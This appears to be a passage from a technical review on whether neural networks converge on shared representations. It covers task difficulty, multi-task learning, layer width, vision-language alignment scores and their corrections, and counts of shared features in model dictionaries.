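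As the tasks got harder, the networks' dynamics became more alike in all four, while their weights moved further apart. Networks trained on harder tasks also varied less in their errors when the researchers doubled the length of the trials or the delay. The dynamics never became identical, however. On this measure, the average difference between networks was about ten times the small difference between two samples of activity from a single network.

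When Huang and colleagues compared patterns of activity with SVCCA, which ignores their order in time, agreement didn't rise consistently with task difficulty. They argue that a recurrent network computes through changes in its activity, so its dynamics matter more than the patterns themselves. That is reasonable for their purpose, but the experiment gives little support to the claim that a hard task leaves less of a representation free. Their measure of dynamics also drops the weakest directions of activity, which together hold 1% of the variance and could contain some idiosyncratic features.

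### How dynamics can agree while weights differ

An invented example with two units and no input shows how both results can hold. In network A, the first unit keeps 0.9 of its own activity at each step and the second keeps 0.5. In network B, each unit's new activity is 0.7 times its old activity plus 0.2 times the other's. Activity in B therefore shrinks to 0.9 of its size at each step when both units are equally active, and to 0.5 when one is positive and the other equally negative.

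B's dynamics are A's rotated by 45 degrees, so a measure that allows for rotation gives a distance of 0 between them. The measure for weights allows only for reordering, and gives 0.4. If a harder task required the slower pattern not to fade at all, A's weights would become 1 and 0.5, and B's would become 0.75 and 0.25. The distance between the dynamics would still be 0, but the distance between the weights would rise to 0.5.

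The tanh units in the experiment can't rotate this freely, and Huang and colleagues offer a different explanation. On an easy task, a network can rely largely on the random features it starts with. On a harder one it has to build new features, so its weights move further from their initial values, and networks with different initial weights end up further apart. Consistent with this, the weights changed more on harder tasks. When the researchers kept the task fixed but used a training setting that makes networks change their features more, the dynamics again became more alike and the weights less alike. But the networks' behaviour on longer trials became more varied, so similar dynamics on the training task don't guarantee similar behaviour elsewhere.

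Part of the increase in weight distance may be due only to larger weights. The measure isn't adjusted for weight size, so doubling every weight in two networks doubles the distance between them.

The experiment is limited evidence about spare capacity for two reasons. First, the main runs used no weight decay, so no explicit penalty discouraged unneeded features. When the researchers added a penalty that favours sparse or low-rank weights, the networks became more alike in dynamics, weights and behaviour, which they attribute to the loss of features irrelevant to the task. Second, every network had 128 units however hard the task was, so in the m/d bound, m presumably rose while d stayed the same, whereas developers usually raise both.

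### Different solutions to a single task

Networks can reach very different solutions even when they have no spare units. In *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks*, Turner, Dabholkar and Barak (2021) trained 10,000 networks with two units and four weights to move from one state to another in a fixed time. Some settled at a stable point near the target, some kept circling past it, and others passed through it once and then faded towards zero.

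They also trained 400 networks, with 20 to 50 units each, on each of three larger tasks. In one of these, the network receives two pulses and must produce a third after an equal interval. Some networks timed both intervals with the same sequence of activity, and others used a separate sequence for each. When the second pulse came later than it ever had in training, networks of the first type produced their output without waiting for it. Even networks with identical settings differed in whether they reused the sequence. But when the researchers reduced each network to a graph of its possible states, the 400 networks gave only a few different graphs.

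Turner and colleagues point out that a complex task could leave either less or more free, since it places more constraints on a network but may also allow more algorithms. The contravariance principle is safest when the harder task contains the easier one. For example, a network that solves three copies of the flip-flop task also solves two. Most of Huang and colleagues' comparisons were of this type. It is less clear what to expect when one task is harder than the other but doesn't contain it.

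A task can also fix some parts of a network and leave others free. In *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026), networks learned to switch among four rhythms. In every run, the units for the slowest rhythm were largely separate from those for the other three. How those three rhythms shared units, and how the network switched between them, depended on the starting weights.

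For some tasks, ordinary training finds only one of the possible solutions. In *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks*, Qian and Pehlevan (2025) gave networks two noisy streams of numbers and a cue indicating which stream to add up. They trained 40 networks, using ten seeds at each of four scales of starting weights, and all 40 stored the running total as a position along a line of nearly steady states. They then trained another network on the same task, penalizing it when its activity could linearly predict an earlier network's. It found a solution based on oscillations instead. On some tasks, solutions found this way did better than the usual ones under unfamiliar conditions.

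They had to choose the penalty carefully. With CKA and several other scores, a network could have kept the usual solution and lowered the similarity almost to zero by adding irrelevant activity, as the objection from spare capacity predicts. They also exempted the activity that drives the output, because any two networks that solve the task must share that part.

The task allowed other solutions, so the 40 networks agreed because of how training works. This supports Huh and colleagues' claim that training favours simple solutions, at least for this task. Turner and colleagues' networks show that the same bias doesn't always lead to a single solution.

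### How many tasks it takes to fix the hidden variables

Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2024), in *Disentangling Representations through Multi-Task Learning*, prove that enough tasks can force a network to represent every variable behind its input. In their setting, each input depends on D hidden variables, which the network observes through noise and a fixed nonlinear distortion. Each task asks whether a weighted sum of the variables is above a threshold, and the network answers with a probability. A network whose probabilities are all optimal must encode the best available estimate of all D variables if three conditions hold:

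- There are at least D tasks.
- The tasks' weights span all D directions.
- The observations are noisy.

Suppose the hidden variables are fur and stripes, and the two tasks are to judge whether each is above 5. The network's estimate of each variable has a standard deviation of 2. If it gives an 84% probability for fur, its estimate of fur must be one standard deviation above the threshold, at 7. If it gives 16% for stripes, that estimate must be one standard deviation below, at 3. Each probability gives the distance from a threshold, and two distances in different directions fix a point in the plane. Without noise, the network could answer 100% and 0%, which would show only which side of each threshold the point is on.

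If the outputs pass through a standard S-shaped function, a linear map can approximately recover the estimates from the network's activity. If the thresholds are also random and there are many more tasks than variables, the network represents the variables along nearly perpendicular directions.

The simulations largely agreed with the theorem. The researchers trained recurrent networks and small transformers with 64 units, then fitted a linear decoder on three quarters of the range of the hidden variables and tested it on the rest. With two variables and 24 tasks, the decoder typically explained 96% of the variance for recurrent networks. It did badly when there were fewer tasks than variables. With as many tasks as variables, it worked almost perfectly for transformers, but for recurrent networks it improved more gradually if there were many variables.

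The network also had to perform the tasks at the same time. When a recurrent network did two tasks one at a time, with a cue indicating which one to do, it kept a separate memory for each, and a decoder could no longer recover the two variables.

Vafidis and colleagues suggest that this could explain the convergence that the Platonic hypothesis describes, since networks trained on sufficiently diverse tasks would all have to represent the same variables. But the theorem only covers what a layer must contain, so a network could add the unread grass unit and still meet every condition. Single units don't have to match between networks either. In the trained networks, units typically responded to mixtures of both variables.

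### When another task adds no constraint

Whether the tasks span all directions can matter more than how many there are. The table lists three photographs and their correct answers on three linear tasks.

| Photograph | Fur | Stripes | Grass | Task 1: fur + stripes | Task 2: 2 × (fur + stripes) − 12 | Task 3: fur − stripes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bear | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 8 | 10 |
| Zebra on sand | 5 | 5 | 0 | 10 | 8 | 0 |
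| Zebra on grass | 5 | 5 | 8 | 10 | 8 | 0 |

Task 1 depends on one direction in a three-dimensional space. The other two directions form a plane, which a linear network may represent strongly, weakly or not at all. Task 2 leaves the same plane free, because one hidden unit that computes fur + stripes is enough for both tasks. Task 3 depends on a direction that the first two tasks don't use. The network now has to distinguish the bear from the zebras, and only the grass direction remains free.

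In general, the number of free directions is the number of directions along which the data vary minus the rank of the matrix of task weights. The rank is the number of linearly independent tasks, so a thousand tasks that all depend only on fur + stripes have rank one. Even the directions that the tasks use can be rotated or stretched, as in Braun and colleagues' formula.

A harder task isn't necessarily a broader one. If researchers demand a lower error on task 1, the network must measure fur + stripes more precisely, but the plane stays free. In a ReLU network, the extra precision may raise m without adding a new variable.

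More varied data also makes networks' outputs agree on more inputs. If no training photograph contains grass, networks may respond to it in any way. Training on photographs with grass teaches them not to let it change the score, but their hidden layers can still represent it.

### Adding tasks in a controlled setting

In *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, Park (2026) varied the number of tasks while keeping the subject the same. Small transformers answered questions about 5,075 real cities, identified only by arbitrary code numbers. The seven tasks included finding the distance between two cities, the angle formed by three, and whether one city lies inside the area enclosed by several others.

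When the models learned a single task, their representations of the cities varied substantially even between seeds. Models that learned two or three tasks were more alike, even if they had no task in common. Their average CKA reached about 0.85 in the later layers and hardly rose from two tasks to three. Learning more than one task also reduced the variation between seeds.

The linear example doesn't fully explain this convergence. For six of the seven tasks, a linear decoder could already recover both coordinates of each city from the representations of a model trained on that task alone. Models couldn't learn the seventh task, determining whether two line segments cross, when trained on it alone. A second task therefore added little information about the cities' locations, but it still made the geometry of the representations more alike.

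Some of the effect could come from the data. Park kept the total number of training examples, counting repeats, at 42 million, but each task added a million distinct examples. A model trained on two tasks therefore saw twice as many distinct examples as a model trained on one, and saw each of them half as often.

The high CKA scores also don't mean that the models had no room for other representations. Park took a model that had learned all seven tasks and trained it further on questions about 100 invented cities. When those questions included the distance task, the model represented the new cities outside its existing map, and a decoder's errors in locating them were nearly ten times as large as when Park left that task out.

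Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, trained pairs of networks on the same images and varied only the labels. In one pair, one network learned to name shapes and the other learned to name digits. In other pairs, each network learned two attributes, one of which they shared, and in the last pair both learned shape, digit and colour. The networks' representations were more similar when their tasks overlapped more. But the number of classes also rose, from 8 or 10 to 800, so the tasks became broader as well as more similar. In separate experiments, networks that shared more of their training examples were also more alike, and the effect was strongest when both the data and the tasks overlapped.

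### Why 78 vision models can't isolate breadth

The evidence from ordinary models is harder to interpret. Huh and colleagues tested 78 vision models on the 19 classification tasks of VTAB, a benchmark that measures how well a model's representation transfers to new tasks. They froze each model, trained a linear classifier on its representation, and counted a task as solved if the model reached at least 80% of the best score among the 78. They then grouped the models by how many tasks they solved and measured how much the models in each group agreed on an image's ten nearest neighbours among 1,000 photographs of places. Models in the groups that solved more tasks agreed more with one another.

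VTAB measures how useful a representation is after training, not how many tasks it was trained on. Sixty of the models were ResNets trained with contrastive objectives, mostly on different image collections, many of them synthetic. The number of training objectives hardly varied among these models, so the images probably explain most of the differences in their scores. Networks trained on photographs should solve more VTAB tasks than networks trained on synthetic patterns, and their representations of photographs of places should also be more alike.

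Of the remaining models, one was a ResNet with random weights and 17 were vision transformers that ranged from tiny to giant and had learned from labels, from captions or from images alone. If the larger transformers solved more tasks and resembled one another, the cause could be their size, design, data or training recipe. To isolate the effect of breadth, researchers would have to change only the number of tasks.

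### No direct count

No study appears to count recurring neurons or dictionary features while varying the number of tasks. The nearest is *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), which trained small networks to compute between one and six logic gates (such as AND and OR) at once and counted the different explanations that fitted each network's activity. The number of explanations fell as the number of gates rose to four, with no significant change after that. This suggests that a network that performs more tasks has less structure open to interpretation. But the explanations were counted separately for each network, and two networks could each have a single explanation without sharing any features.

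*Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* comes closer to the right measurement. It reports on small models trained with different seeds on data with 64 known features, and identifies the features that both models represented. However, the experiments varied the number of units instead of the number of tasks. Repeating them with a fixed number of units and a growing number of tasks would give the missing count of shared features.

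## Whether larger models share more

Developers usually train larger models on more data, so it is hard to tell whether size alone makes representations more alike. "Larger" can also refer to a model's width (the number of units in its layers), its overall scale (width, depth and amount of training data combined), or the size of the dictionary that researchers use to inspect it, which isn't a property of the model. A result about one of these sizes may not hold for the others.

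### How wide layers can agree when their units differ

Theiss and colleagues proved that extra width allows a network's similarity matrix to vary over a wider range. Width can still make trained networks more alike if training gives their layers the same statistics in every run.

In the simplest version of this idea, each run draws its n units independently from the same distribution. The similarity of two inputs, divided by n, is then the average over units of the product of each unit's responses to them. If that product has a standard deviation of 1 across units, the average has a standard deviation of 1/√n across runs, which is 0.1 for 100 units and 0.01 for 10,000. The difference between two runs has a standard deviation √2 times as large, or about 0.14 and 0.014. This holds for every pair of inputs, so the whole similarity matrix differs less between runs as the layers widen.

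Individual units needn't match between runs. Suppose each unit has ten incoming weights, spread evenly and independently over some range, and two units match if their corresponding weights all fall in the same tenth of the range. Two random units then match with a probability of one in 10 billion. Two layers of 10,000 units each contain 100 million possible pairs, so the chance of finding even one match is about 1%.

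*A Rainbow in Deep Network Black Boxes* (Guth, Ménard and colleagues, 2023) extends this argument to deep networks. Units in the second layer take their input from units in the first, which differ between runs, so the second layer's weights can't come from the same distribution in every run. Guth and colleagues assume that the distribution is the same up to a rotation. If one run's first layer is a rotated version of another's, the weights that take input from it rotate in the same way, and the two rotations cancel. Under this assumption, they prove that as the network gets wider, the representation in every layer approaches a fixed one, up to a rotation.

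Yamins and Nayebi's exact theorem doesn't rule this out, because the alignment here is only approximate at any finite width. But layers can be very closely aligned with hardly any matching units, so the unknown constant κ in their approximate bound matters a great deal.

### Tests in trained networks of different widths

To test the theory, Guth and colleagues trained image classifiers whose widths varied by a factor of 64. They used the training images to find the rotation that brought each network's activity closest to that of a wide reference network, then measured the remaining error on test images.

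In networks with fixed spatial filters, trained on small images from CIFAR-10, the error fell with width at every layer. In ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet, it fell at most layers, but in the last few layers it was still about as large as the activity itself at the greatest width tested.

They also built new CIFAR-10 networks by drawing random weights from distributions fitted to the weights of trained networks. When the new networks were wide enough, they classified images about as well as the trained networks, although none of their individual units had been trained. The method worked less well in narrow networks and on harder datasets.

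Guth and colleagues found more direct evidence about spare capacity. In one layer of 128 units, they could restrict the incoming weights to about 30 directions without losing accuracy. Those directions recurred across training runs, up to a rotation. The remaining variation in the weights looked like randomness left over from the starting values.

*Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales* (2023) reports a similar limit. On a simple image task, networks of different large widths agreed in their individual predictions throughout training, and their internal representations were also consistent. On ImageNet and in language modelling, differences between widths grew as training went on. Part of the difference came from the random starting weights. The variance from this source shrank in proportion to 1/width, as the averaging argument predicts, and averaging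 the outputs of several networks removed it. But narrow networks averaged this way still did worse than one wide network, so narrow networks also differ from wide ones systematically.

The averaging argument therefore works best when a network is very wide for its task. It explains how overall geometry can converge while most units still differ between runs, but it gives less reason to expect convergence on demanding tasks.

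### What more data can and can't fix

Adding data doesn't necessarily have the same effect as adding width. Shi and colleagues studied linear autoencoders, which compress an input and reconstruct it using only weighted sums. They trained pairs of these networks on separate samples of up to 65,536 examples and also simulated unlimited data.

Without weight decay, none of the 48 pairs of networks at any sample size agreed closely enough on nearest neighbours, distances or CKA to pass tests fixed in advance. None of 500 pairs with unlimited data passed either. The starting weights determined how much each network stretched its directions, and the reconstruction task did not favour any particular amount. With weight decay or small starting weights, pairs agreed reliably from 4,096 examples upward.

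Nonlinear networks depended less on their starting weights than the theory suggested. Shi and colleagues compared a nine-dimensional layer near the output of image classifiers trained on 250,000 images. All 96 pairs agreed on nearest neighbours even without weight decay, although the researchers had predicted they wouldn't do so reliably.

More data may reduce disagreement between models when it comes from learning too little about particular inputs. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy, 2026) compared language models with text-embedding models, which turn a passage into a single vector. The models agreed more about the neighbours of frequent words than about those of rare words. The pattern was consistent with noise inversely proportional to the square root of a word's frequency, so a word would have to appear four times as often to halve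 its noise.

### The score of 0.16 between vision and language models

Much of the evidence about overall scale comes from comparing vision models with language models. Huh and colleagues used 1,024 images from Wikipedia with their captions. For each image, they found the ten images that a vision model placed closest to it. They then found the ten captions that a language model placed closest to the image's own caption, and counted how many belonged to those ten images. The score for two models is the average overlap for their best-matching pair of layers.

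Language models that predicted text better generally scored higher, but the score reached only 0.16 out of 1, which means the two models agreed on an average of 1.6 of the ten neighbours. This is still far above chance, since two unrelated models would agree on about 0.1 of the ten.

The better language models were often larger and trained on more data, so the trend doesn't show which of these mattered. It also doesn't show whether larger models really had more in common or whether the measure was biased towards them.

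### Correcting for width and for the choice of layer

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger and colleagues identify two ways in which larger models can receive higher scores without being more alike.

With a fixed number of test inputs, wider layers receive higher scores on similarity measures such as CKA, even when the layers are unrelated. These measures add up many small chance correlations between the coordinates of two models, and wider layers have more of them.

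Depth can also make larger models appear to share more. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest similarity score. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs of layers, while two 48-layer models have 2,304. The best of 2,304 scores will tend to be higher than the best of 144 even if every match is due to chance.

Their correction has four steps:

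1. Compare every pair of layers and record the highest score.
2. Shuffle the captions so that they no longer belong to their images, using the same shuffle for every layer. Then compare all the layers again and record the new highest score.
3. Repeat the shuffle many times, and find the threshold that only about 5% of the scores exceed.
4. Subtract the threshold from the original score, and rescale the result so that perfect agreement still scores 1.

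In symbols, the corrected score is

(score − threshold) / (1 − threshold)

or zero if the score is below the threshold. Suppose a small pair of models scores 0.30 with a threshold of 0.10, and a large pair scores 0.50 with a threshold of 0.40. Their corrected scores are 0.22 and 0.17. The large pair looked more alike before the correction and less alike after it.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. CKA's correlation with the language models' ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. The correction changes neighbour overlap much less because its chance level depends on the number of neighbours and test inputs, not on the width of the model. They conclude that larger models increasingly agree on which inputs are close together, but they find little evidence that the overall geometry converges.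 Even among near neighbours, the models didn't agree on the distances.

Bangachev and colleagues explain both findings differently. They argue that width has a real effect on representations, because a wider layer has room for feature directions that interfere less with one another. In 30 models, the directions learned by SAEs were closer to perpendicular in wider layers. Two models might also represent the same features at different strengths, as in the stretched tiger layer. Inputs that share many features would then be close together in both models, but the exact distances would differ.

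### Whether the correction removes too much

Shi and colleagues object that the threshold may come from a different pair of layers than the score. Suppose the best-matching layers score 0.50 and would score 0.10 by chance. Another pair of layers might score 0.45 by chance because their activity spreads over many directions. The correction would then subtract about 0.45 instead of 0.10.

The table gives the rank correlation between language model size and CKA for each of four model families. The correlation is 1 if CKA always rises with size and −1 if it always falls.

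| Family | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When Shi and colleagues chose the layers in advance, either in the middle of the model or at the end, the correction didn't reverse the trend in any of the families. This undermines the claim that overall convergence results only from width and depth.

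The case for convergence isn't strong either. The researchers had only three sizes of LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA, too few for a reliable trend. Correcting each pair of layers separately before choosing the best pair should have avoided the mismatch, but it also reversed the LLaMA-1 trend, contrary to their prediction. In the middle layers of BLOOMZ, the trends also depended on how the researchers prepared the data. CKA and neighbour overlap both rose with model size under Huh and colleagues' method, which limits extreme values, but fell under simple rescaling.

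*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) makes a different objection. Gröger and colleagues compared a local measure that ignores distances with overall measures that depend on them, so their comparison mixed two differences. To separate these, the paper connects all the inputs in a minimum spanning tree, the network of links with the shortest total length, and compares the trees of different models. Larger models shared more links, even after the correction, and the paper concludes that agreement about relationships extends beyond near neighbours. However, Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the links shared by two models' trees joined an input to its nearest neighbour, so this measure mostly repeats the local one.

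The trend with size weakened when You and colleagues also required the lengths of the links to agree. They tried three levels of strictness, and even at the middle one, a link whose relative length differed by 10% between two models counted for less than a thousandth as much as an exact match. A weak trend at that level rules out precise agreement but not approximate agreement.

### Larger collections and better captions

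Even agreement about neighbours depends on the size of the collection. Among 1,024 images, the nearest neighbours of a car may be the few other cars. Among millions, the nearest neighbours can be cars in the same pose for a vision model, but may be captions about the same make of car for a language model.

*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) enlarged the collection to 15 million captioned images. The overlap between the ten nearest neighbours in one vision model and those in one language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of models that both used images, or both used text, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections. When neighbours were defined as the nearest 1% of the collection instead of the nearest ten items, agreement between vision and language stayed about the same as the collection grew. Vision and language models therefore share broad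 categories much more than fine distinctions.

Shi and colleagues ran a similar test with collections of 256 to 16,384 images and included language models that differed only in seed. The rates of decline they report imply that the overlap fell by about 91% for vision-language pairs and 58% for pairs of vision models, but only 4% for pairs of Pythia-410M models with different seeds. The weak agreement between vision and language is therefore a poor guide to how much two runs of one model share. But the Pythia models all had 410 million parameters, so this test doesn't show whether larger models agree more between seeds.

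Koepke and colleagues also checked whether the trend reported in 2024 had continued. Recent language models scored higher than older ones on tests of knowledge and reasoning, but their representations were no more similar to a vision model's.

A later study, *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026), suggests that the captions were part of the problem. It compared 21 language models with a recent vision model. With the Wikipedia captions, agreement correlated at 0.46 with the language models' scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. With detailed captions written by people to describe the images, the correlation was 0.66, and the correction from Gröger and colleagues didn't change it. It was still 0.59 after another model had shortened those captions to a tenth of their length, so the stronger correlation seems to come from how well the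 captions describe the images, not from their length.

Better captions also raised the scores. Some pairs of vision and language models exceeded 0.3, about twice the 2024 maximum, measured with the same number of images and neighbours. Pairs of models trained on the same kind of data scored about 0.5.

Herbst and colleagues found that much of the agreement lay in a small part of each representation. For most models, agreement did not fall when they kept only the strongest directions of the activity, which held 40% of the variance. About 100 directions captured most of the agreement, out of the 1,536 to 5,120 dimensions in the language models. This test only measures what language models share with vision models, so the other directions may still be useful to the language model or recur in other language models.

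### A smaller fraction can be a larger number

These scores don't measure the fraction of features that two models share, because a few strong features can dominate the geometry of a representation. Suppose two networks share 100 features, each with a variance of 1, and each network also has 900 features of its own, each with a variance of 0.01. If all the features vary independently, the shared ones make up 10% of each network's features but about 92% of its variance.

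The fraction of shared features can also fall while their number rises. Paulo and Belrose found that 42% of latents were shared for Pythia-160M (about 13,800 of 32,768) and 30% for Llama 3 8B (about 39,300 of 131,072). These figures don't show a trend with model size, because the dictionary size changed too.

Dictionary size has this effect even when the model stays the same. In GPT-2 small, the matched share fell from 83% to 55% as the dictionary grew, while the number of matched latents rose from about 2,550 to 6,760. Neither trend is evidence about how much two models share.

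Counting neurons avoids this problem because it doesn't require a dictionary. Gurnee and colleagues classed 4.16% of the small GPT-2's 36,864 MLP neurons as universal, or about 1,530, compared with 1,253 in the medium model. Both the fraction and the number were lower in the larger model, whereas Dravid and colleagues found that only the fraction fell with size. Two sizes of GPT-2 are too few to establish a trend.

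Neither of the comparisons of dictionary features between model seeds varied model size, so they don't show whether larger models share more features. To find out, researchers would have to train several seeds at every model size, and several dictionaries for each seed.

Researchers would also have to decide whether to keep the dictionary size fixed as models grow. If a larger model has more features, a dictionary of fixed size may capture only the most common ones. These recur most reliably, so the larger model could appear to share more than it does. Increasing the dictionary size with model size would include rarer features, but it would also lower the match rate between two dictionaries for the same model. Researchers could estimate how much of any change came from the dictionaries by using both designs and comparing two dictionaries for the same model at each size.
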